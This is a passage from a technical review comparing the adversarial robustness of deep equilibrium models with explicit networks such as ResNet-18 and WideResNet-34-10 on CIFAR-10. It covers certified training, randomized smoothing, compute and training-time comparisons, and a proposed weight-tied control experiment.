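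Chu and colleagues don't explain how their attacks computed gradients through the solver, which uses Anderson acceleration. They report no results for intermediate-state attacks, AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that inexact gradients have raised concerns about obfuscation in earlier DEQ evaluations, and the same concern applies here.

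The neural ODE that failed when Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested it also relied on Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points. Until someone runs a similar test on the stable DEQ, its results are weak evidence that Lyapunov constraints improve adversarial training.

### Monotone DEQs

Monotone DEQs come with a guarantee that does extend to the input. Their cell has the form σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights W must satisfy

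z · (I − W)z ≥ m‖z‖²

for every z and some positive m. This ensures that exactly one fixed point exists. It also means that a change of size δ in the input moves the fixed point by at most ‖U‖δ/m, where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U can stretch a vector.

When the hidden state is a single number, the monotonicity condition on its weight is w ≤ 1 − m, so even w = −5 is acceptable. For x = 1 and no bias, the fixed point is 1/6. Plain iteration alternates between 0 and 1 forever, but damped iteration with λ = 0.1 converges. Monotone DEQs therefore need a solver that converges as well as weights that meet the condition.

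The bound on the input is useful only if it is small compared with the distance to the decision boundary. Gao and colleagues point out that such global bounds tend to be conservative and that methods built on them require specific forms of DEQ. The multiscale models in the adversarial training studies do not have these forms.

### Certified training with interval bounds

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change to the image alters the prediction. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A certified accuracy of 35% can therefore be better evidence of robustness than an accuracy of 50% under a weak attack.

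Interval bound propagation proves robustness by replacing every number in the network with a lower and an upper bound. In a deep explicit network, the intervals between these bounds usually grow with every layer. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (Wei and Kolter, 2022) shows that in a suitably restricted monotone DEQ, the intervals converge to their own unique fixed point. The paper reports certified robustness comparable to that of explicit networks of similar size.

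A cell with a negative weight shows how this works and what it costs. Let the cell be −0.5z + x, with x between 0.9 and 1.1. The largest output comes from the smallest state, so the limits satisfy

upper = −0.5 × lower + 1.1, lower = −0.5 × upper + 0.9.

The solution is an interval from 0.47 to 0.87. The true fixed point, x/1.5, only varies between 0.60 and 0.73. The bound is valid but three times as wide as the true range, which makes some robust predictions impossible to certify.

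*CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) solves the same kind of enlarged problem with a different restriction. To guarantee convergence, it requires W to have a norm below 1 even when every weight is replaced by its absolute value. Scaling W down alone makes many of its directions almost inactive, so *CerDEQ* first moves W towards the nearest orthogonal matrix and then scales it. Training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD-AT minimises the loss on the adversarial examples its attack finds.

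On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, their DEQ reached 35.02% certified accuracy on average over five runs, compared with 34.42% for a seven-layer convolutional network with the same number of parameters. They report 33.13% for Wei and Kolter's model. The best DEQ run had 50.03% clean accuracy, 35.28% certified accuracy and 37.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so its true robust accuracy must lie between 35.28% and 37.9%. The DEQs trained with PGD-AT or TRADES have no certified lower bound, but they classify about 75% to 80% of clean images correctly.

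Certified training therefore sacrifices a lot of clean accuracy for its proof, and the loss grows with the difficulty of the task. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Li and colleagues certified 5.55% of images at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 12.02%. In shorter CIFAR-10 runs, the choice of gradient made little difference. The unrolled gradient gave 32.79% certified accuracy, and a backward solve with Anderson acceleration gave 32.47%.

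These figures also cast doubt on a comparison by Chu and colleagues, who report 80.25% clean accuracy and 23.58% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 for Wei and Kolter's type of model. No attack within the certified range can push accuracy below the certified 33.13%, so Chu and colleagues must have tested a model trained differently, perhaps for a smaller range. Outperforming that model on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that their method outperforms interval-bound training at its best.

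### Randomized smoothing at larger scale

Randomized smoothing places no restriction on the cell, so it works with ordinary multiscale DEQs. Gao and colleagues classify 10,000 copies of an image with random noise of standard deviation s. If p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies assigned to the leading class, the prediction cannot change within an l2 distance of

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The guarantee has a failure rate of at most 0.1% per image.

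Serialized smoothing uses warm starts to speed this up, but its correction for dependent votes reduces the certified distance. For example, if reruns from zero suggest that up to 5% of the leading class's votes might change, p falls from 0.9 to 0.855 and R from 0.64 to 0.53. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at four l2 distances, with s = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and s = 1 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Solver | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Seconds per image |
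|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 steps from zero | 67 | 45 | 23 | 12 | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 steps, warm start | 66 | 45 | 23 | 11 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 step, warm start | 63 | 45 | 22 | 12 | 1.79 |
| ImageNet | 14 steps from zero | 45 | 39 | 33 | 28 | 88.33 |
| ImageNet | 3 steps, warm start | 44 | 39 | 33 | 28 | 27.48 |
| ImageNet | 1 step, warm start | 40 | 34 | 32 | 27 | 15.21 |

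The largest speed-up is about sevenfold on CIFAR-10 and sixfold on ImageNet. Certification takes 15 seconds per image, which is practical for an evaluation but not for most everyday uses.

These figures are not comparable with robust accuracy at an l-infinity range of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an l2 distance of 1.74, more than any distance in the table. An l2 guarantee of 0.5 covers l-infinity changes of only about 2.3/255. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (2021) notes theoretical limits on how well probabilistic methods can certify l-infinity robustness.

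Smoothing combines well with adversarial training. When Gao and colleagues trained a smaller DEQ on noisy images altered by two-step PGD, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 38% to 43% at a distance of 0.5 and from 22% to 30% at 1.0. Accuracy at distance zero stayed at 62%. Gradient obfuscation can't have produced these gains, because they are in certified accuracy.

### Guaranteed convergence without guaranteed robustness

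*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* restricts the cell to guarantee convergence when L is below 1, which could be useful in adversarial training. However, the bound on L covers changes in the state but not in the image, so ℓ in the earlier formula has no limit and the model has no certified robustness.

With L = 0.03, the restriction lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly three points. On ImageNet, the unrestricted DEQ reached 61.83%, while a model with L = 0.794 did better, at 62.86%, and one with L = 0.026 did worse, at 60.89%. The unrestricted model probably had more to gain from running longer, because the experiment stopped every solver after 14 iterations and this model always reached that limit.

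Guaranteed convergence can still be slow. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.794, eight plain iterations may leave up to 16% of the initial distance to the fixed point. With L = 0.03, a single iteration leaves at most 3%. Every state after the zero start is then almost the same, so attacks through intermediate states should be only slightly stronger than ready-made attacks. But such a model is close to a shallow explicit network that applies the cell once.

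No published work appears to have trained this model adversarially. A useful first test would be to run PGD-AT with the exact gradient and several values of L below 1, at the 8/7 budget that failed for DEQ-Large. If the solver converged on attacked images and Square remained weaker than PGD, the constraint would have removed the false robustness. Clean and robust accuracy would then show how much capacity the model had lost to the constraint.

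## Comparison with explicit networks of equal size and equal compute

At equal size, adversarially trained DEQs are about as robust on CIFAR-10 as explicit networks but less accurate on clean images. At equal compute they probably do worse, though this judgement is based on estimates from published training times because neither of the two main studies matched compute.

### Results at equal size

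Yang, Pang and Liu compared DEQ-Large with ResNet-18, and DEQ-XL with WideResNet-34-10, which is deeper and much wider than ResNet-18 and has about 48 million parameters. Yang, Li and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 comparison and added TRADES. Both groups took their figures for the explicit networks from earlier work led by Tianyu Pang, a co-author of both studies.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for an l-infinity perturbation radius of 8/255. The worst case is the lowest accuracy under any attack the researchers tried. Differences are relative to the explicit network in the same group.

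| Training and size | Model | Clean | Worst case | Clean difference | Worst-case difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 10 million | ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 48.51 | – | – |
| | DEQ-Large, 2022 | 79.67 | 47.12 | −2.85 | −1.39 |
| | DEQ-Large, 2023 | 77.89 | 47.58 | −4.63 | −0.93 |
| PGD-AT, 48 million | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07 | 52.19 | – | – |
| | DEQ-XL, 2022 | 81.17 | 51.70 | −4.90 | −0.49 |
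| TRADES, 10 million | ResNet-18 | 81.47 | 49.14 | – | – |
| | DEQ-Large, 2023 | 74.92 | 50.33 | −6.55 | +1.19 |
| | DEQ-Large, 2023, with random-state loss and input updates | 78.89 | 51.50 | −2.58 | +2.36 |

With PGD-AT, the DEQs were slightly less robust than the explicit networks at both sizes. With TRADES, DEQ-Large was slightly more robust than ResNet-18 even without the random-state loss or the input updates. Those two methods therefore account for only about half of the 2.36-point lead in the last row.

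Every DEQ in the table has lower clean accuracy than its explicit counterpart. The other models in the 2023 study also fall short, by 1.89 to 7.67 points. Because DEQs and ResNet-18 are about equally accurate after normal training, the shortfall seems to arise during adversarial training.

An explicit network can also trade clean accuracy for robustness, so the lead in the last row may not be an advantage of DEQs. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) reports results for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with a variant of TRADES that also perturbs the weights. Widening the range of the training attacks from 4/255 to 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 50.67% to 55.35% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.36% to 84.88%, or about one point gained for each point lost. If the same rate held for ResNet-18,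 giving up 2.58 points of clean accuracy would bring its robust accuracy to about 51.8%, slightly above the DEQ's 51.50%. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a different network.

Waseda and colleagues also rank methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy. By this crude measure, the best DEQ (130.39) nearly matches ResNet-18 trained with TRADES (130.61). Every other DEQ in the two studies is at least three points behind its explicit counterpart.

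### "Competitive" or behind

Yang, Pang and Liu call the robustness of their DEQs "competitive with or even slightly higher than" that of the explicit networks, but the 2023 follow-up describes the same results as falling behind.

The difference comes from which attack one reads. The 2022 study reports PGD-10 and AutoAttack separately:

| Model | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
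| ResNet-18 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 48.51 |
| DEQ-Large | 47.12 | 48.37 | 47.12 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 52.19 |
| DEQ-XL | 51.70 | 54.09 | 51.70 |

The DEQs compare favourably with the explicit networks only under AutoAttack, where DEQ-Large is within 0.14 points of ResNet-18 and DEQ-XL is 1.90 points ahead of WideResNet-34-10. Under PGD-10, the DEQs are 6.46 and 4.90 points behind, respectively.

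The AutoAttack column overstates the robustness of the DEQs. AutoAttack was stronger than ten-step PGD on both explicit networks, as expected, but weaker on both DEQs, probably because it overfitted to approximate gradients. The 2023 study compares each model's lowest score across attacks, which avoids crediting a DEQ for an attack that failed. By this measure, the 2022 DEQs trail the explicit networks by less than 1.5 points.

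Increasing model size seems to improve worst-case accuracy at least as much for DEQs as for explicit networks, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Going from the smaller to the larger model raised worst-case accuracy by 4.58 points for the DEQs and 3.68 for the explicit networks. Clean accuracy rose less for the DEQs, by 1.50 points compared with 3.55 for the explicit networks.

### How much weight the differences can bear

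Both studies report single training runs without error bars. With a sampling error of about 0.5 points for each robust accuracy, the difference between two of them has an error of up to 0.7. (Testing both models on the same images reduces this somewhat, because both tend to fail on the hard ones.)

Retraining adds more variation. Waseda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 five times with each of two methods, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of just under 0.5 points for both. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from retraining alone. Together, the two sources of variation give an uncertainty of about one point, so differences of less than two points are inconclusive.

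By this standard, the PGD-AT results in the first table and the plain TRADES model's 1.19-point lead are ties in robustness. The full method's 2.36-point lead is large enough to be real, but that model was the best of eight DEQs in the 2023 study, and picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones. The lead also depends on input updates that no one has attacked with a full gradient. All the clean-accuracy gaps are larger than two points.

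DEQs may vary more between runs than ResNets do. The three DEQs that Yang, Pang and Liu trained with the exact gradient at larger solver budgets had clean accuracies between 73.16% and 81.17%, with no trend across budgets. If retraining alone can cause differences this large, even some of the clean-accuracy gaps between DEQs and ResNets are uncertain.

Published baselines can differ by more than any robustness gap in the first table. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, and Waseda and colleagues trained the same explicit networks with the same standard methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

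| Network and training | Baseline in the DEQ studies | Waseda and colleagues | Gonçalves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 82.52 / 48.51 | 83.77 / 42.42 | 85.04 / 44.28 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47 / 49.14 | 81.25 / 48.54 | 84.02 / 46.98 |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD-AT | 86.07 / 52.19 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 87.57 / 48.18 |

Robust accuracy for ResNet-18 with PGD-AT varies by about six points across the three baselines. DEQ-Large trails the strongest baseline by 1.39 points but leads the weakest by 4.70. Part of the spread may come from when training stops, since robust accuracy on new images often falls late in adversarial training. The DEQ studies used the strongest baseline in every row, which is the right choice for testing whether a DEQ can match a well-trained explicit network.

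CIFAR-10 is also the only dataset in both studies, and small gains often fail to carry over to other settings. Gonçalves and colleagues tested FPCM, an add-on module that adjusts a network's high- and low-frequency features, on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. It raised robust accuracy by 1.86 points with PGD-AT but lowered it by 2.42 points with MART, a relative of TRADES that concentrates on misclassified images. The effect of the random-state loss likewise reversed between PGD-AT and TRADES.

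### Differences in training and testing

The training recipes differ in ways that probably put the DEQs at a disadvantage. Adversarially trained ResNets normally use stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a weight decay of about 0.0005 and early stopping, and years of tuning have shown that these details matter a great deal. The DEQs were trained with a recipe carried over from normal training, which used the Adam optimiser and omitted weight decay because it made the loss undefined. Yang, Li and colleagues say they failed to transfer the usual techniques and leave better recipes to future work.

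A better training recipe might therefore close part of the gap. But if DEQs can't be trained with the settings that make adversarial training work well, that is a disadvantage of the design, and a comparison shouldn't correct for it.

The choice of readout favours the DEQs. A ResNet classifies from its last layer, while the 2022 study tried three readouts for each DEQ and reported the best. The "competitive" result came from DEQs that average all their states, which is legitimate if the attacker knows about the averaging. With the ordinary equilibrium readout, worst-case accuracy was 37.27% for DEQ-Large and 43.97% for DEQ-XL, which is 11 and 8 points below the explicit networks.

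The DEQs were also tested with many more attacks, up to 144 versions of PGD in the 2023 study, which lowers their worst-case scores relative to a model tested with only two. But the quality of the gradients probably matters more. Backpropagation gives an attacker the exact gradient of a ResNet, while every attack on the DEQs used an estimate. An attack that backpropagates through the whole solver could lower the DEQ scores further, and there is no comparable untested attack on the ResNets.

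### Counting the computation

Parameter counts are a poor measure of computation, even among explicit networks. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-18 (46.2 million versus 11.2 million) but needs 12 times as many operations to classify an image (6.66 billion versus 0.56 billion). Neither DEQ study reports the number of operations in its cell, so compute has to be measured in applications of the cell.

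With PGD-10, each training batch needs eleven gradients. For a DEQ with a forward limit of eight iterations and an unrolled gradient of five steps, each gradient takes up to 8 + 5 = 13 applications of the cell and backpropagation through five of them. The whole batch takes up to 143 applications forward and 55 backward.

Suppose the network had no solver and instead applied the same cell eight times, backpropagating through all eight applications. One batch would take 88 forward applications of the cell and 88 backward passes through it. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward application, the total time is equivalent to 198 forward applications for the DEQ and 176 for the eight-step network. If it takes twice as long, the totals are 253 and 264. The DEQ saves almost no time, because its extra forward work cancels what it saves in the backward pass. These totals leave out the solver's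 own arithmetic and the Jacobian penalty, both of which add to the DEQ's time.

### Training times

Training speeds allow a rough comparison with ResNets. On one RTX 3090 GPU, DEQ-Large trained at about 30 images per second with PGD-AT. The adversarial part of the schedule takes 82 hours at that speed, or 104 hours with TRADES.

Several studies of explicit networks report how long adversarial training took. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports 18 hours for 200 epochs of ResNet-18 training on 45,000 images, using a single Titan Xp. Normal training took 1.66 hours, so PGD-10 took almost 11 times as long, as expected with eleven gradients per batch. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports about 6 hours for ResNet-18 and a day for a WideResNet-34, on a machine with four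 Titan Xp cards. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 124 seconds per epoch for the larger ResNet-50, with 20 attack steps instead of ten.

The next table gives these times as speeds. The A100 figure comes from Waseda and colleagues, who report 0.122 seconds per batch of 128 images.

| Network | Attack steps | Hardware | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ-Large | 10 | One RTX 3090 | 30 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | One Titan Xp | 139 |
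| ResNet-18 | 10 | Four Titan Xp | 463 |
| WideResNet-34 | 10 | Four Titan Xp | 116 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | One A100 | 1,049 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | One RTX 4090D | 404 |

ResNet-18 trained 4.6 times as fast on a Titan Xp as DEQ-Large did on an RTX 3090, which is a newer and faster card. On an A100, a data-centre card that is probably faster than the RTX 3090 for this work, ResNet-18 trained 35 times as fast. If both models ran on the same card, the ratio would therefore probably lie between these two figures. Differences in software could also change it, and a DEQ's many small operations may leave more room for optimisation than a ResNet's.

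At equal compute, the fair comparison for DEQ-Large is a larger network than ResNet-18. If the WideResNet-34 run used all four cards, each card processed about 29 images per second, which matches the speed of DEQ-Large on a newer card. Waseda and colleagues put the training time of their own method at about 10 hours for 100 passes with WideResNet-34-10 on an A100, or roughly 140 images per second. Both figures suggest that training WideResNet-34-10 takes no longer than training DEQ-Large.

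With PGD-AT, that network reached 86.07% clean and 52.19% worst-case accuracy, compared with 79.67% and 47.12% for the 2022 DEQ-Large. At roughly equal training time, the DEQ is about six points less accurate on clean images and five points less accurate under attack, and its only advantage is that it has far fewer parameters.

The full 2023 method does better in this comparison. Its worst-case accuracy of 51.50% is close to the 51.75% that Waseda and colleagues measured for WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES, and above the 49.33% that Gonçalves and colleagues measured. Its clean accuracy is 5.4 points lower than in the first measurement and 7.5 points lower than in the second. The input updates also make inference eight times slower, which training time doesn't reflect.

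### The missing control

Even a careful comparison with ResNets could not show whether solving for a fixed point affects robustness, because a DEQ differs from a ResNet in at least two other ways that could also affect it. A DEQ reuses one set of weights, and it feeds the image into every step.

The eight-step network from the count above would be a control that isolates the effect of the fixed point. It would apply the same cell eight times, starting from zero, and classify from the eighth state. Both the attack and the weight update would use gradients from ordinary backpropagation through all eight steps. The network would need about as much computation as the DEQ.

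The explicit control would be easy to build because DEQ training already starts with 16,000 updates of a shallow weight-tied network, trained by ordinary backpropagation on clean images. When the DEQ switches to its solver, the control would instead keep training this network, now on adversarial images. A second version with 13 steps would match a DEQ whose output includes the five damped steps.

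The control would also be simpler to test. Its gradients are exact, so standard AutoAttack would not rely on gradient estimates, and there would be no solver that could make the model look more robust than it is. An evaluator would still have to try attacks on intermediate states if the model used an early or averaged readout.

If the weight-tied control matched the DEQ in clean and worst-case accuracy, the fixed point would add nothing to robustness beyond what reusing the weights provides. If the DEQ did better under equally strong attacks, this would be the first good evidence that solving for a fixed point helps. *Revisiting Implicit Models* makes the first outcome more likely, since it found that plain weight-tied networks beat DEQs after normal training. But that study did not test the networks under attack, and adversarial training could change which network does better.

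The same control also applies to the two methods for regularizing the path. Yang, Li and colleagues justify these methods by arguing that only DEQs receive the image at every iteration and have a final layer that can classify from any state, but an eight-step weight-tied network has both properties. One could apply the random-state loss and the input updates to that network without change, and any benefit might turn out to have little to do with equilibrium.

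Neither DEQ study includes such a control, and no newer size-matched comparison seems to exist. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, from early 2026, surveys work on DEQ robustness and lists only one study published after these two, by Gao and colleagues on randomized smoothing.

### Where DEQs save memory

A DEQ's expected advantage over an explicit network is lower memory use. Backpropagation through the eight-step control must store the internal results of eight applications of the cell, compared with five for the unrolled gradient and one for the exact gradient. The attack doesn't change these ratios, because each PGD step can discard its stored results before the next step.

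The memory saving from eight to five is modest, and the adversarially trained DEQs that work best use the unrolled gradient. The exact gradient would save more memory, but it needs a larger solver budget to converge, so it takes more time. An explicit network can also save memory by taking more time. The control could store only its eight states and recompute the inside of each cell during backpropagation, which would add 88 forward applications per batch.

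Memory does not limit adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 trains on a single Titan Xp. Yang, Pang and Liu give time as the reason they did not test adversarially trained DEQs on ImageNet. Their only memory measurement compares the three readouts with each other, so neither study shows how much memory a DEQ saves relative to a ResNet of the same size.

The memory saving could matter for large images or very deep computations, where an explicit network might not fit on the available hardware. But adversarial training multiplies training time by about eleven and leaves peak memory nearly unchanged, so saving time becomes more important relative to saving memory. Deep equilibrium models are therefore poorly suited to adversarial training, because they save memory by taking more time.

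### Explicit networks in 2025 and 2026

Explicit networks have improved since the DEQ studies, mostly in clean accuracy at the smaller size and in both accuracies at the larger one.

Waseda and colleagues traced part of the usual trade-off to two problems in methods that train on clean and attacked images together. The first is that pulling the two internal representations together moves the clean one towards the corrupted one, which works against correct classification. Their method, AR-AT, therefore moves only the attacked representation. The second is that clean and attacked images have different statistics, which a shared batch-normalisation layer mixes, so AR-AT keeps separate statistics for each during training. They got their best results by also averaging the weights over training.

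Gonçalves and colleagues add a module, A3, near the end of the network. It learns to scale down internal signals that attacks exploit. During training, it also scales those signals up to produce an example of what to avoid. The module adds 0.27 million parameters to ResNet-18 and less than 0.4% to its computation.

The table compares these methods with the DEQs. It gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the explicit networks and worst-case robust accuracy for the DEQs.

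| Model | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44 | 50.28 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES with A3 | 83.77 | 49.27 |
| DEQ-Large | TRADES | 74.92 | 50.33 |
| DEQ-Large | TRADES, random-state loss, input updates | 78.89 | 51.50 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT with weight averaging | 90.06 | 54.03 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT with A3 | 86.64 | 51.62 |
| DEQ-XL | PGD-AT | 81.17 | 51.70 |

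At about 10 million parameters, the full DEQ method still has the highest robust accuracy in the table, by 1.22 points. This lead depends on the input updates, and the method's clean accuracy is 7.55 points lower than AR-AT's. The DEQ trained with TRADES alone matches AR-AT's robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 11.5 points lower.

At the larger size, explicit networks have higher clean and robust accuracy than DEQs. AR-AT leads DEQ-XL by 8.89 points on clean images and 2.33 points under attack. The highest robust accuracy that Waseda and colleagues list for WideResNet-34-10 is 57.10%, which is 5.40 points above DEQ-XL. That result comes from combining TRADES with weight perturbation and randomized training, and its clean accuracy is 86.10%. No one has published DEQ-XL results with TRADES or either path method, so the larger DEQ may have more room to improve than the smaller one.

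The newer explicit results need the same caution as the DEQ results. With PGD-AT on ResNet-18, A3 raised accuracy by 9.50 points under a 100-step PGD attack but by only 3.00 under AutoAttack. The input updates for DEQs also helped more against PGD than against AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues did check for gradient obfuscation. They found that accuracy fell with more attack steps and wider ranges, and that Square was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks.

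Some of these techniques might carry over to DEQs. AR-AT keeps separate batch normalisation statistics, which have no direct equivalent in multiscale DEQs because those use group normalisation. Weight averaging looks easier to transfer, and it raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-34-10 with AR-AT by 3.26 points. But averaging the weights of a DEQ could break convergence. For example, one cell could have a Jacobian with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0), and another a Jacobian with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0). Both Jacobians have a spectral radius of 0, so plain iteration converges for each cell. Their average has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) and a spectral radius of 2. Checkpoints from one training run would be much more alike than these two cells, but anyone averaging a DEQ's weights would still have to recheck the residuals.

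The best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard are even further ahead, but they are much larger networks that also train on extra images and use far more computation. They show what adversarial training can achieve with explicit networks but are little help in comparing the two designs at equal size. The leaderboard's rule against optimization loops would also exclude a DEQ with input updates.
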